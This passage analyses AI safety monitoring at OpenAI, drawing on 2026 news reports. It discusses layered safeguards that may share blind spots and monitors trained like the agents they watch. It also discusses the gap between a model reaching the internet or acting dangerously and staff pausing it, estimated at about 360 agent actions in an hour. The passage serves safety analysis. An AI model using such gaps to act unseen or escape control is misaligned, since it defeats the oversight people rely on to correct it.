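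OpenAI uses several layers of safeguards so that if one fails, the others can limit the harm, but these layers may share weaknesses. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that automated systems investigate possible violations, and that the company expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models. If the monitor and the agent were trained similarly, both might treat the same dangerous action as harmless. A safety case would need to test how often the monitor misses actions that the other layers also miss.

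Detection may also take much longer than stopping. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article, reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. But under the targets that Help Net Security described in August, an alert could take 30 minutes, and staff then had up to 30 more to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the work. An agent that acted every ten seconds could take about 360 actions in that hour, compared with three or four in 35 seconds. The Japanese article adds that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This removes the wait for staff in that case, but the model has already reached the internet by then.
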